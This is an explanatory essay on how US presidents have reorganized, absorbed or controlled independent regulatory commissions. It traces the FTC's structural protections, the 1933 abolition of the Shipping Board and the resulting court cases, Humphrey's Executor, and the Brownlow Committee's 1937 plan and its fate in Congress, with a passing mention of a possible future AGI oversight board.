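# Presidential reorganization power and the absorption of independent commissions, from the Brownlow Committee to a possible AGI board

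## What makes a commission independent, and how a president can reorganize it

Independent commissions are US government agencies that several members run together and that Congress designed to act without direct presidential control. They include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and unfair competition. Since the 1930s, presidents have tried to move these commissions into cabinet departments, abolish them, or bring them under White House direction.

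Suppose Congress creates a five-member board, places it outside every department and gives its members long fixed terms so that no president can control it. A later president wants to move the board's work into the Department of Commerce, under a secretary the president can dismiss. Can the president do that alone, and if not, what must Congress do?

The same question would arise for an AGI board. No such federal body exists, but Congress could create one with authority over the development or use of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work). Its independence might matter because the president's administration would itself use such systems, and a board under presidential direction would find it hard to refuse the administration anything.

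The Constitution leaves the design of agencies mostly to Congress. *Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017), from the Congressional Research Service, traces this to the clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers. Under that clause, Congress creates offices, decides where to place them in the government and sets their powers. If a statute authorizes "the Commission" to issue a rule, a rule signed by the secretary of commerce instead has no legal basis, even if an executive order directs the secretary to sign it. A president therefore needs a new or existing law that permits abolishing a commission or giving its powers to someone else.

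### The parts of insulation

Insulation is the set of legal features that keep a president from directing a commission. The FTC's statute is a good example because Congress included most of these features and left out a few.

The best-known source of a commission's independence is removal protection, a rule that lets the president dismiss a member only for a stated cause. For Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members, the U.S. Code section *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal* lists the causes as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a policy disagreement is not enough. The Supreme Court upheld that clause in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935 and struck it down in June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The president can now dismiss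 FTC commissioners at will.

Commissioners serve seven-year terms that end in different years, because Congress gave the first five members terms of three, four, five, six and seven years from September 1914. As a result, between two and four terms expire during a four-year presidency. Someone who replaces a member mid-term serves only the rest of that term, and a member whose term has expired stays until a successor takes over. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, a survey of the statutes behind federal agencies, Datla and Revesz (2013) argue that a fixed term restrains a president somewhat even without removal protection. That restraint depends on the president's reluctance to dismiss people early, without which the seven-year term is only a maximum.

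The partisan balance rule allows no more than three of the five commissioners to belong to one party, but it sets no minimum for the other party. President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, as Techdirt reported in *Trump Illegally Purges FTC's Democratic Commissioners, Gutting What's Left Of Agency Independence* (2025), and the commission still complied with the cap with no Democrats. The cap also doesn't require a president to fill empty seats. Datla and Revesz cite research that found longer vacancies where a seat has to go to the other party.

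A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a vote counts. Congress set none for the FTC, as the Supreme Court noted in *FTC v. Flotill Products* in 1967, and provided only that a vacancy does not impair the powers of the remaining members. The commission therefore sets its own quorum. The Federal Trade Commission's *Quorums* (2005) changed the requirement from three members to a majority of those in office and not recused from the matter, which on a literal reading allows one remaining commissioner to act alone. Congress could prevent a few remaining members from acting for the commission by fixing a number in statute, as it has for the National Transportation Safety Board. But a president could then halt the commission by dismissing enough members and nominating no replacements.

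Congress gave the commission itself the power to write rules on unfair or deceptive practices, but it did not forbid the White House to review the drafts. For decades presidents exempted commissions from that review. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) points out that the exemption rested on an executive order, not a statute. President Trump ended it in 2025.

The FTC has little protection from presidential control over its budget requests. Most agencies send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, which can change them before Congress sees them. Congress has given some agencies protections against this. For instance, the president must pass on the Social Security Administration's request without revision, and several commissions send theirs to OMB and Congress at the same time. Datla and Revesz list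 the FTC among the agencies with neither protection. These protections may lead to smaller budget increases. Datla and Revesz cite a study by Kenneth Meier, who found that from 1970 to 1976 the budgets of independent regulatory commissions grew by 5 percent on average, compared with 12 percent for regulatory agencies under the president.

The FTC is much stronger in court. The Department of Justice conducts most federal litigation, so the Attorney General may decline to bring a case for an agency that lacks its own lawyers. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Commencement, defense, intervention and supervision of litigation and appeal*, the FTC may sue in its own name when it seeks an injunction or redress for consumers, defends one of its rules or enforces a subpoena. In other civil cases it must first notify the Attorney General, and it may proceed alone if the Attorney General has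 not acted within 45 days. It can represent itself before the Supreme Court only if the Attorney General agrees, refuses to take the case or lets 60 days pass. Even when the Attorney General argues the case there, the department cannot settle it or concede error without the commission's consent. These rules matter when an agency disagrees with the government's Supreme Court lawyers. Margaret Lemos, whose work Datla and Revesz cite, found some conflict between the two in roughly 27 percent of the cases she studied on how agencies interpret statutes.

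Finally, the FTC sits outside every department, so it is not subject to any secretary's general power to manage a department. A commission inside a department can still have other features of independence. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas, is in the Department of Energy but has a partisan cap and its own lawyers.

In fact all of these features come apart. The table gives the position of five commissions as Datla and Revesz found it in 2013.

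| Commission | Removal protection in the statute | Partisan cap | Own lawyers, at least for some cases | Budget or testimony free of OMB control, at least in part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC | Yes (void since June 2026) | Yes | Yes | No |
| SEC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FCC | No | Yes | No | No |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Reserve Board | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

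No two rows match. Datla and Revesz conclude that agencies lie on a continuum rather than dividing into "independent" and "executive" ones. They infer a legal rule that the president, acting within the office's constitutional powers, may do to a commission whatever is allowed with an ordinary agency, unless Congress has prohibited it by statute.

Courts have sometimes read removal protection into statutes that do not mention it. The Supreme Court did so in *Wiener v. United States* (1958) because the commission in question judged legal claims, and lower courts later assumed the same protection for the SEC. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that long-standing custom can protect an agency too. Datla and Revesz reply that nobody can tell how much custom would be enough. Custom kept the exemption from White House review in place only until one president withdrew it, which supports their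 view, at least as a prediction. Drafters who want a board to have a particular protection are therefore safer writing it into the statute.

The FTC's commissioners have lost their protection from dismissal by the president, but the rest of the commission's structure survives. Its statute contains a separability clause, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court holds one invalid, so the five seats, the seven-year terms, the partisan cap and the power to sue are all still law. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Wiley, describes the commission's leaders as wanting to keep an enforcement role distinct from the Justice Department's even as presidential control grows. It is doubtful how distinct that role can be, because the FTC's lawyers still go to court without the Attorney General but work for commissioners whom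 the president can dismiss.

### Transfer, abolition, consolidation and absorption

"Reorganization" covers several different operations. The last statute that let presidents propose them has expired but remains in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) lists the six actions the statute allowed, which fall into four basic types.

A transfer puts an agency, or some of its functions, under another agency's control. A function here is a legal power or duty, such as enforcing a particular act. In 1972 Congress transferred the FTC's functions under the Flammable Fabrics Act to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the FTC kept its other functions.

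Abolition ends a function or an agency. It is easy to combine with transfer, because an agency whose functions have all moved elsewhere has nothing left to do, and the expired statute allowed a president to propose abolishing such an agency. Congress combined the two when it set up the FTC in 1914, abolishing the Bureau of Corporations and giving the bureau's employees and functions to the new commission.

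Consolidation joins two agencies, or parts of them. Internal restructuring leaves an agency's powers where they are but changes who inside the agency exercises them, which can still do harm. A reorganization plan of 1950, printed in the notes to the FTC's section of the U.S. Code, moved the supervision of staff, the distribution of work and most control over spending from the commissioners to the chair. The plan took no power over business from the FTC, but it let the president, instead of the commissioners, choose the chair, who runs the agency from day to day. A second plan, in 1961, allowed the commission to delegate decisions to a single commissioner or to staff. President Kennedy kept a safeguard for the minority in that plan, under which a majority of the commission less one member (two out of five) could call any such decision back for review.

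Absorption is the transfer of a commission, or of all its functions, into a department or another agency under the president's control. If the commission itself moves, its members can keep voting inside the department under their own terms and partisan cap, as the energy commissioners do. If only its functions move to the secretary, the terms, cap, quorum and vote all disappear, because those rules applied to the commissioners, not to the functions.

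### Four routes to reorganization

Congress can do any of these things by ordinary statute. A president may draft the bill, but both houses must pass it, usually after work by committees with a stake in the old arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress remains free to abolish commissions or to split them up and distribute their powers. Congress can also reorganize agencies through appropriations. In 1987 the House voted no administrative funds for the assistant agriculture secretary who oversaw the Forest Service and the Soil Conservation Service. Under a compromise, Congress funded a new assistant secretary without authority over either service, and the directors of both services reported directly to the secretary. Congress occasionally gives the president a specific reorganization task by statute. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 directed the president to submit,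 within 60 days, a plan for moving agencies into the new department.

Presidents also had a quicker route. Between 1932 and 1984 Congress periodically gave them reorganization authority, a temporary power to propose changes in agency structure under special congressional procedures. From 1939 they made these proposals in documents called reorganization plans. For most of the period a proposal took effect unless Congress voted against it, so opponents needed the votes to block it. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, and according to the Congressional Research Service most took effect. The authority expired at the end of 1984. Reviving it unchanged would not help a president against most commissions, because the statute bars any plan that abolishes or transfers an independent regulatory agency or all its functions.

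That leaves the powers a president and agency heads already hold, mainly under section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code (3 U.S.C. 301). It allows the president to authorize the head of any executive branch department or agency, or another official whose appointment needs Senate consent, to perform functions that the law gives to the president or that the official may otherwise perform only with the president's approval. The president must put the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, remains responsible for what the official does, and may revoke the delegation at any time. The Congressional Research Service adds that the administration cannot move the money for these functions between budget accounts unless Congress has allowed it.

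Under 3 U.S.C. 301, presidents can delegate their own functions. Congress gave the FTC's powers to the commission, so a president cannot use the section to give them to a secretary. But if Congress gives a power to the president, and the president delegates it to the head of a board, the next president can take it back by signing an order.

Department heads have their own authority to reorganize. Under 5 U.S.C. 301 they can make regulations for running their departments, and other laws often let them divide the work as they see fit. The secretary of the interior created the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil and gas, by directive in 1982. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the department split the service's work among three new units, again without a new statute. The secretary could do this because a 1950 reorganization plan had moved most of the department's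 functions from its component offices to the secretary. This authority does not override a statute that requires a particular arrangement, or reach a commission outside the department. A commission becomes vulnerable to it once absorbed into a department. When the commission's functions belong to the secretary, the secretary can usually divide them among other offices by memo, unless Congress has written an exemption like the one it gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency inside the Department of Homeland Security.

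The remaining route is to leave the commission in place and control it. A president can name the chair, fill vacancies with allies or leave them empty, cut the budget request before Congress sees it, review draft rules and, since June 2026, probably dismiss the members of most commissions. Because no function is transferred, the limits on transfers do not apply, and the only legal question is whether a statute forbids the particular step. This may well be enough for a president who mainly wants different decisions, and it avoids a fight in Congress. It is also easier to undo than an absorption, because the commission's statute is unchanged and the next president can appoint different people.

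## 1932–1937: The first reorganization laws and the abolition of the Shipping Board

Herbert Hoover began arguing in the 1920s, as secretary of commerce, that Congress should let presidents reorganize the executive branch, subject to some form of congressional disapproval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority* (2001), Hoover believed in "scientific management" and thought a president could act decisively where Congress was slow and open to interest groups. As president, he asked for the power in 1932, and Congress granted it on June 30 in Title IV of a spending law, a few months before he stood for reelection.

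The act let the president reorganize by executive order. He could move an independent agency, or any of its functions, into a department, move a bureau from one department to another, or merge functions inside a department. He then had to send the order to Congress and wait 60 days. If Congress adjourned early, a new 60 days began when it next met. If a majority of either house voted during that time to disapprove all or part of the order, whatever it rejected was void. This was an early legislative veto, a vote by one or both houses that blocks an executive action without going to the president for signature.

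If the president concluded that an agency created by statute should be abolished and its functions moved or ended, Congress allowed him only to report that conclusion and recommend a law. Congress also listed four aims for the reorganizations. Three were to group agencies by purpose, reduce their number and end overlap, and the fourth was to "segregate regulatory agencies and functions from those of an administrative and executive character". Absorbing an independent commission fits badly with that fourth aim, because it puts regulation under the head of an executive department.

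On December 9, 1932, a month after losing the election, Hoover sent Congress 11 orders affecting 58 agencies and parts of agencies. Because he could not abolish commissions that Congress had created, he kept many of them in an advisory role and moved their administrative work to departments. A shipping periodical of the time, in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes collection, corrected reports that the orders had put the United States Shipping Board under the Department of Commerce. It pointed out that the 1932 act did not authorize this.

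The House rejected all 11 orders on January 19, 1933, so none took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House committee was reluctant to bind the next president, and Hoover's own budget director told its members that making the changes just before an inauguration would be unwise.

Hoover had already urged Congress, on January 3, either to leave his orders alone or to give Franklin Roosevelt much larger powers, with no congressional veto and no ban on abolishing functions. Congress chose to grant the larger powers. Hoover signed the revised law on March 3, his last full day in office, and Congress amended it again on March 20.

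The 1933 act allowed the president to abolish any agency or function, though not an executive department. It also removed the one-house veto. Orders still had to go to Congress and wait 60 days, but Congress could stop them only by passing an ordinary law. If the president vetoed that law, Congress needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress justified this by declaring a "serious emergency" in the economy, and it limited the power to two years.

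### The order of June 1933

The Shipping Board was a regulatory commission that also oversaw a business, the Merchant Fleet Corporation, which operated government ships. Under the Shipping Act of 1916, the board regulated the rates and agreements of ocean carriers, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission did for railroads. The act allowed the president to remove a commissioner for the same causes that Congress had listed for the FTC.

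In 1932 Congress cut the Shipping Board from seven members to three, one each from the Atlantic, Pacific and Gulf coasts, in Title III of the same law that gave Hoover his reorganization power. It set staggered three-year terms and allowed no more than two members from one party. Congress would hardly have redesigned the board so carefully if it planned to get rid of it or expected the president to do so with his new power under Title IV.

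Roosevelt abolished the Shipping Board in 1933, in one sentence of a long order that also reorganized the national parks, government purchasing and the immigration service. Section 12 of *Executive Order 6166* (Office of the Federal Register, 1933) provided that the board's functions "are transferred to the Department of Commerce" and that the board "is abolished".

Roosevelt signed Executive Order 6166 on June 10, 1933, a few days before Congress adjourned. In *Message to Congress Transmitting Executive Order 6166*, Roosevelt (1933) denied trying to take advantage of the timing and said the changes would save more than $25 million. He suggested that Congress could restore anything it disliked at its next regular session, though it could do so only by passing a law that he could veto. TIME's *The Cabinet* reported a brief outcry from politicians and no action by either house. The order took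 effect on August 10.

Abolishing the board removed the commissioners from office, so Roosevelt did not have to accuse any of them of neglect or malfeasance. It also ended the terms, the partisan cap, the regional seats and the requirement that two commissioners agree. The staff lost their jobs unless the secretary rehired them within four months with the president's approval. The records and any property still needed went to the department.

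The board's functions passed intact to the secretary, who could now demand records from a shipping line or strike down its rates under the same sections of the 1916 act. A new Shipping Board Bureau inside the department did the daily work. The order had no clause on cases pending before the board, but the 1932 act kept existing orders and permits in force after a transfer and let a court continue a lawsuit against the new holder of the function if someone asked within twelve months. In practice, the department took over the board's business. In 1934, for example, the secretary opened an investigation into a pricing system that a group of carriers had put in a tariff dated May 1933, before Roosevelt signed the order.

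### Isbrandtsen-Moller and Swayne & Hoyt

Two groups of shipping companies argued in court that the secretary had never lawfully acquired the board's powers.

The first was Isbrandtsen-Moller, a carrier that had stayed out of the "conferences" in which shipping lines agreed on rates. In November 1935 the secretary ordered it to file a summary of its recent cargoes and the prices it had charged. The company sued, arguing that Congress had never meant to let the president abolish the Shipping Board, and pointed to the careful redesign of the board in the 1932 law. If Congress had meant to, the company argued, the law was unconstitutional because it made a department head a lawmaker and judge as well and gave the president no adequate standard to follow. The company also complained that the secretary had handed the regulatory work to James Peacock, president of the Merchant Fleet Corporation,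 one of its competitors.

In *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co. v. United States* (1936), a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the suit. The judges found it doubtful that the 1933 act covered the board, but they thought Congress had since settled the doubt by letting the order take effect and funding the Department of Commerce to carry out the shipping laws. The spending acts, passed in 1934 and 1935, cited Executive Order 6166. The judges saw no constitutional difference between giving these powers to a board and giving them to a department. Congress had already given wide regulatory powers to the secretaries of agriculture, labor and the interior. The company argued that an independent regulator was better for the public, and the judges replied that "perhaps that is so", but that the choice belonged to Congress.

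The company appealed and lost again, on narrower grounds. In *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co., Inc. v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the 1932 act had barred the president from reorganizing the board. But Congress had dropped that prohibition in 1933 and added the words "independent establishment" to the list of agencies he could reorganize. If any doubt remained, the justices wrote, Congress appeared to have ratified the transfer in three annual appropriation acts. The company objected that these were casual references. The justices did not decide that point and relied instead on the Merchant Marine Act of June 1936, in which Congress had described the board's functions as "now vested in the Department of Commerce" under Roosevelt's order and had moved them to a new independent body, the United States Maritime Commission.

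That move also let the justices avoid the constitutional questions. The new commission had adopted the department's outstanding orders as its own in October 1936, so Isbrandtsen-Moller now had to obey a commission whose authority nobody disputed. The justices assumed, "without deciding", that the secretary had lacked the power to issue the order. They could do this because the order only required the company to provide information and did not determine any of its rights.

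The Supreme Court could not avoid the issue a month later, in *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937). The carriers in that case ran ships between the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific coast, and charged two dollars a ton more to customers who would not promise to ship only with them. The secretary found that the real purpose was to keep out competitors, and canceled the rates. This order did change the carriers' legal rights, so the Court had to decide whether the secretary's action was valid.

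Justice Stone's opinion for the Court upheld it, again without ruling on Roosevelt's order. Stone reasoned that Congress could have abolished the board and given its work to the secretary, so it could also approve what the secretary had done, even if the transfer by executive order "was ineffectual". He counted both the appropriation acts and the 1936 act as approval, giving the appropriation acts more weight than the Court had given them a month earlier.

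The carriers also objected that this approval came after the fact. Stone distinguished between a law that creates a new liability for finished transactions and one that corrects a mistake in how officials ran the government. He reasoned that the correction did the carriers no injustice, because they had received a hearing and court review and had known all along that the secretary claimed these powers. Justice Sutherland was the U.S. Supreme Court's only dissenter and gave no reasons.

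In the two decisions, the justices left Executive Order 6166 in effect without ruling on whether it had been lawful when Roosevelt signed it. They did not decide whether the 1933 act covered a regulatory commission, whether an order that reached Congress days before adjournment had been before it for the required time, or whether Congress could constitutionally let the president choose which agencies to abolish.

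These gaps matter because the secretary had only the order to rely on for almost eight months, between August 1933, when it took effect, and April 1934, when Congress passed the first of the appropriation acts. A carrier that had brought its case to judgment in that period could have forced a court to answer the questions the Supreme Court later avoided, and it might have won, but by 1937 that was no longer possible.

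Ratification by appropriation favors a president who reorganizes first and defends the change later. Once a department has taken over a commission's work, Congress has to fund that work, and a spending bill that names the new arrangement may legalize it even if members never debated the transfer. But in *Florida v. Becerra* (2021), a dispute over federal health rules for cruise ships, a federal court quoted *Swayne & Hoyt* and added that Congress must speak clearly to ratify what an agency has done. A lump sum for the department, with no mention of the transfer, would probably not be enough.

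### Dismissing commissioners instead

Roosevelt tried a different method, dismissal, on the FTC in the same summer. The leading case on dismissals at the time, *Myers v. United States* (1926), favored him.

Frank Myers was a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. An 1876 law allowed the president to remove postmasters of his rank only with the Senate's consent, but in 1920 President Wilson dismissed him without asking the Senate. Myers sued for his lost salary, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that the Constitution gives the president the executive power and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. Because the president cannot do this alone, Taft argued, he must be able to dismiss the subordinates who do it for him. Taft also relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 debated giving the Senate a part in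 removals and decided against it. He also suggested, though the case did not require it, that a president could dismiss even an officer with judge-like duties for exercising them unwisely.

Hoover reappointed William Humphrey, a Republican, to the FTC in 1931 for a term that ran to 1938. In July 1933 Roosevelt asked him to resign. Roosevelt did not accuse him of misconduct, but wrote that he did not feel "your mind and my mind go together" on the commission's work. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in October. Humphrey died four months later, and his executor sued for the salary he would have earned between his dismissal and his death.

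In May 1935, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Justice Sutherland first read the FTC's statute to mean that a president could dismiss a commissioner only for the causes Congress had listed. He then held that Congress could impose that limit. He reasoned that *Myers* applied to "purely executive" officers such as postmasters, whereas the FTC investigated and reported for Congress, which he called quasi-legislative work, and decided cases, which he called quasi-judicial. Congress could require that people doing such work be independent of the president, and officials the president can fire at will are unlikely to stay independent for long. The decision stood until the Court overruled it in June 2026.

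Together the two cases made it far more attractive to transfer a commission's powers than to dismiss its members. Under *Humphrey's Executor*, a president who disagreed with a commissioner had to wait for the term to end. Even a lawful dismissal would open only one seat, which the president had to fill with the Senate's consent and within the partisan cap. But this protection covered only the commissioners. If their powers passed to a secretary, *Myers* applied, and the president could dismiss the secretary for any reason. Roosevelt gained this control over the Shipping Board's work, even though the board's members had the same protection as Humphrey, whom he could not lawfully dismiss.

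Absorption had drawbacks. It required authority from Congress, which could later reverse it, as it did in 1936 by giving the shipping functions to the Maritime Commission. Later presidents moved those functions back into the Department of Commerce and out again. Abolition also removed a whole commission, and most likely many of its staff, whereas dismissal removed only one person.

*Humphrey's Executor* also created a new difficulty for absorbing independent commissions. The 1933 act covered agencies "in the executive branch", and Sutherland had just described the FTC as a body that did no executive work in the constitutional sense. The district judges' doubt in *Isbrandtsen-Moller* came from his opinion, which they cited because they thought the Shipping Board looked more like the FTC than like an executive agency. On that reading, a general law about reorganizing the executive branch might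 not cover independent commissions, and a president who wanted to move one would need explicit authority from Congress.

Roosevelt's general authority to issue reorganization orders expired in March 1935, two months before the Court decided *Humphrey's Executor*. By that summer he could not dismiss FTC commissioners over policy, and he would have needed a new law from Congress to move their commission into a department.

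## 1937–1939: The Brownlow Committee's plan for the commissions and its defeat in Congress

In October 1935, five months after the Supreme Court decided *Humphrey's Executor*, Louis Brownlow proposed to Roosevelt a study of how the president manages the executive branch. Brownlow was a former journalist and city manager who ran a clearinghouse for public administrators in Chicago. Roosevelt took up the idea, and in a letter of March 20, 1936, he told Congress that he had appointed a committee to investigate the executive branch and asked each house to create a matching one (Senate Select Committee on Government Organization, 1937).

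Historians usually call Roosevelt's Committee on Administrative Management the Brownlow Committee, after its chair. Its other members were Charles Merriam, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, and Luther Gulick, who directed an institute of public administration in New York. The political scientist John Dearborn (2018), in *The Foundations of the Modern Presidency*, writes that Roosevelt saw administration as his weak point. Roosevelt also had larger aims, and told Gulick privately that reorganization could bring reforms without a constitutional amendment.

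Another political scientist, Hiroshi Okayama, traces the committee's work on the commissions to Roosevelt's anger at *Humphrey's Executor*. According to Okayama, Roosevelt told the committee to include a plan to abolish the commissions.

The *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (January 8, 1937; reprinted by Teaching American History) mostly concerns the president's own resources. The committee asked for more White House staff, a stronger budget office, a reformed civil service and a new system for auditing government spending. It also wanted to place all administrative agencies under twelve departments, because no president could follow the work of more than a hundred separate bodies. The regulatory commissions were an obstacle to this consolidation.

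### The charges against the commissions

The committee counted more than a dozen regulatory commissions, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. It called them a headless "fourth branch" of the government (Teaching American History, *Excerpts from the President's Committee on Administrative Management*), a phrase the Supreme Court repeated in June 2026 when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. It also called them "irresponsible", meaning that they answered to nobody for their policies. The president could not control them, Congress had found no good way to supervise them, and courts could review only whether they had acted legally.

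Commissioners make policy, for instance when they choose which business practices to pursue, and also decide cases about particular companies. The committee thought that people who make policy should answer to the president, and through the president to voters, but that people who decide cases should be free from political pressure. By this reasoning, a commission whose members do both jobs is either too independent to make policy or too exposed to political pressure to decide cases.

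The committee complained that voters held the president responsible for results that the commissions controlled. It conceded that the commissions had so far been honest and competent, but argued that they had behaved well by choice and that the public would have no remedy if they stopped.

The Brownlow Committee objected that commissioners acted as both prosecutor and judge in the cases they heard. They voted to charge a company and later voted on whether the charge was true. Even if they judged fairly, the company had reason to suspect that they were defending a conclusion they had already reached.

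It is possible to accept one of these complaints without the other. Congress could have dealt with the second by leaving each commission outside the departments and giving its prosecutors and judges different superiors. Only addressing the first requires presidential control, and the committee supported that complaint mainly with a principle of democratic government, not with examples of bad policy. It also forecast that at the current rate there would be 40 to 50 commissions within ten years. That seems exaggerated, because Congress had taken fifty years to create the first dozen or so.

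### Dividing a commission in two

The committee's remedy drew on *The Problem of the Independent Regulatory Commissions*, a staff study by the Cornell political scientist Robert Cushman. Cushman regarded the commissions as separate centers of policymaking that prevented the president from coordinating a program. His study takes up about 40 pages of the committee's published volume, and he later expanded it into a book, according to a note in *The Regulatory Commissions Revisited* (1949).

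Under the plan, Congress would move a commission into a department and then divide it into two sections. The administrative section would be an ordinary bureau. A career official would run it with civil service staff and report to the department's secretary, who reported to the president. This section would write rules, investigate complaints, start cases, hold preliminary hearings, prepare the record of evidence and do any other work that was not essentially judicial.

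The judicial section would decide the cases. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent for long, staggered terms, and they would be protected from removal. The secretary would have no say over their decisions. The section would depend on the department only for what the committee called "administrative housekeeping", which included its budget, general personnel matters and supplies.

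The committee made one exception to this division. When an agency had to decide many routine cases quickly, the administrative section would decide them first, and the judicial section would hear appeals on questions of law.

Suppose that in 1937 a paint manufacturer complained to the FTC that a competitor was bribing its customers' purchasing agents. The table compares how the case would have proceeded under the independent commission and under the committee's plan, if Congress had moved the FTC into the Department of Commerce. The last two rows apply the committee's general rule that all work not judicial in nature goes to the administrative section.

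| Task | In the FTC of 1937 | Under the committee's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate the complaint | Commission staff | Administrative section |
| Decide whether to charge the competitor | Commissioners | Administrative section |
| Take evidence and prepare the record | Commission staff | Administrative section |
| Decide whether the bribery broke the law and order it to stop | Commissioners | Judicial section |
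| Ask a court to enforce the order | Commission | Administrative section |
| Study the paint industry and report on it | Commission | Administrative section |

The five commissioners would have become the members of the judicial section, keeping their terms and their protection from removal. The committee thought their work would change little, because commissioners already spent most of their time deciding cases on records that their staff had prepared. But they would have lost the power to choose the cases. If the secretary of commerce decided not to pursue the competitor, the bribery case would never reach the judicial section.

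This plan was a milder form of absorption than the Shipping Board's, because the secretary would not gain the power to decide cases. It was also more consistent with *Humphrey's Executor*, since it kept removal protection for those who did quasi-judicial work. But it went further than earlier proposals. According to the Senate Select Committee on Government Organization, President Harding's cabinet had proposed in 1922 to place the independent agencies under departments, except those with quasi-judicial functions.

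The committee called the division of work "relatively simple", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the commissions as mostly applying a general legal standard to particular cases, a task it considered both judicial and a matter of policy. Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" in 1914 without listing them, so the FTC made much of its policy by deciding, case by case, what was unfair. If the judicial section kept those decisions, a large part of the policy would remain outside the president's control, but the section would have little left to decide if the secretary could settle the meaning of "unfair" by rule.

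The committee wanted the president to be able to redraw the line between the two sections. It listed as advantages that the executive could work out their details by executive order and that moving a function from one to the other would cause less of a fight than changing an independent commission. For anyone worried about presidential control, this was a serious weakness. A president who disliked the judicial section's decisions could not dismiss its members but might be able to narrow the range of matters they decided, and a hostile secretary could restrict the section's budget.

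The committee defended its plan by pointing out that departments already administered more than twenty regulatory laws. The secretary of agriculture, for example, had powers over meatpackers and stockyards much like those of a commission. In those departments a political appointee also decided the cases, so the committee could fairly say that its plan protected companies better than existing law did. It also mentioned bodies such as the Board of Tax Appeals, which heard disputes that a separate agency had started. These precedents support separating judges from prosecutors, but they don't show that the prosecutors need to work for the president.

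Okayama finds that the committee and its staff could not justify the reorganization, because any such reform would have made administrative policymaking procedurally less fair. Roosevelt insisted that they go ahead with a plan to absorb the commissions anyway. In its report, the committee confidently claimed that the plan would improve fairness, but the plan's details suggest how fairness could suffer. The administrative section would build the record by "a process of sifting and selection", and the judicial section would decide on that record. In the paint case, officials who worked for a politician would choose the evidence, and the judges would have no investigators of their own to find more. The FTC's staff also prepared the record in 1937, but they worked for the commissioners who would decide the case and who could send them back to find out more.

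### The Brookings study and the bills of 1937 and 1938

The Senate had already created its own committee under Harry Byrd, a Virginia Democrat who wanted to cut spending. Byrd's committee hired the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, which delivered a rival report in August 1937 that recommended leaving the commissions alone. As Dearborn recounts, Brookings denied that the Constitution requires a single chain of command under the president. It argued that the commissions did work that Congress would do itself "if it had the time" and settled disputes much as courts did, so the president had no special claim to run them.

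Brookings did agree with the Brownlow Committee that members of Congress were too attached to particular agencies and districts to reorganize the government, and that the president should take the lead. Lewis Meriam of Brookings (no relation to the committee's Charles Merriam) later proposed that presidents issue reorganization orders that Congress could reject by legislative veto. He admitted that no court had decided whether this was constitutional.

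In the 1937 hearings, members of Congress asked Brownlow whether the commissions would stay independent inside a department, and he could not assure them that they would. His answer supports Okayama's finding, because the whole defense of the plan depended on the judicial section's independence.

Roosevelt's allies in the Senate then dropped the proposal. Senator James Byrnes of South Carolina introduced *A Bill To provide for reorganizing agencies of the Government* (1937) on August 16, seven months after the committee reported. It would have let the president reorganize by executive order for three years, but it exempted eight regulatory commissions by name, including the FTC, the SEC and the Interstate Commerce Commission, as well as the Board of Tax Appeals and the Federal Reserve Board. The president could not abolish these bodies, reorganize them internally or transfer any of their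 functions. This was stricter than earlier law. President Wilson had used a wartime act of 1918 to move the FTC's work on coal and coke to the Fuel Administration, which the bill would have prohibited.

Byrnes did propose to abolish one commission, the Civil Service Commission, and replace its three members with a single administrator. The commission oversaw federal hiring, and the president could already dismiss its members at will. The Brownlow Committee had wanted the president to be able to remove the new administrator at any time, but Byrnes's bill provided a fifteen-year term and the same removal protection that FTC commissioners had.

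Congress did not finish the bill that year, and its successor, S. 3331, reached the Senate floor in early 1938. By then members were also angry about Roosevelt's attempt to add justices to the Supreme Court, the economy was in recession, and Germany had just annexed Austria. The new bill still exempted the regulatory commissions. Members fought mainly over Roosevelt's power to reorganize other agencies and over a proposal to move control of spending from the Comptroller General, whom Congress regarded as its agent, to the president's budget office.

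Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana proposed that no reorganization take effect until both houses approved it. The Senate rejected his proposal 39 to 43 on March 18, according to *75th Congress > Senate > Vote 115* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Ten days later, a motion to send the bill back to committee failed 43 to 48, according to Voteview, and the Senate passed the bill 49 to 42.

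Opponents mainly charged that the bill would make Roosevelt a dictator. The New Zealand Herald's *Powers of President* (1938) reported that leading figures in both parties had fought the bill on this ground and that it had aroused great public interest. On March 29, Roosevelt published a letter denying that he had the qualifications or the inclination to be a dictator, which drew more attention to the charge. Representative Hamilton Fish, a New York Republican, replied that if the House defeated the bill, Roosevelt would not even get the chance to become one.

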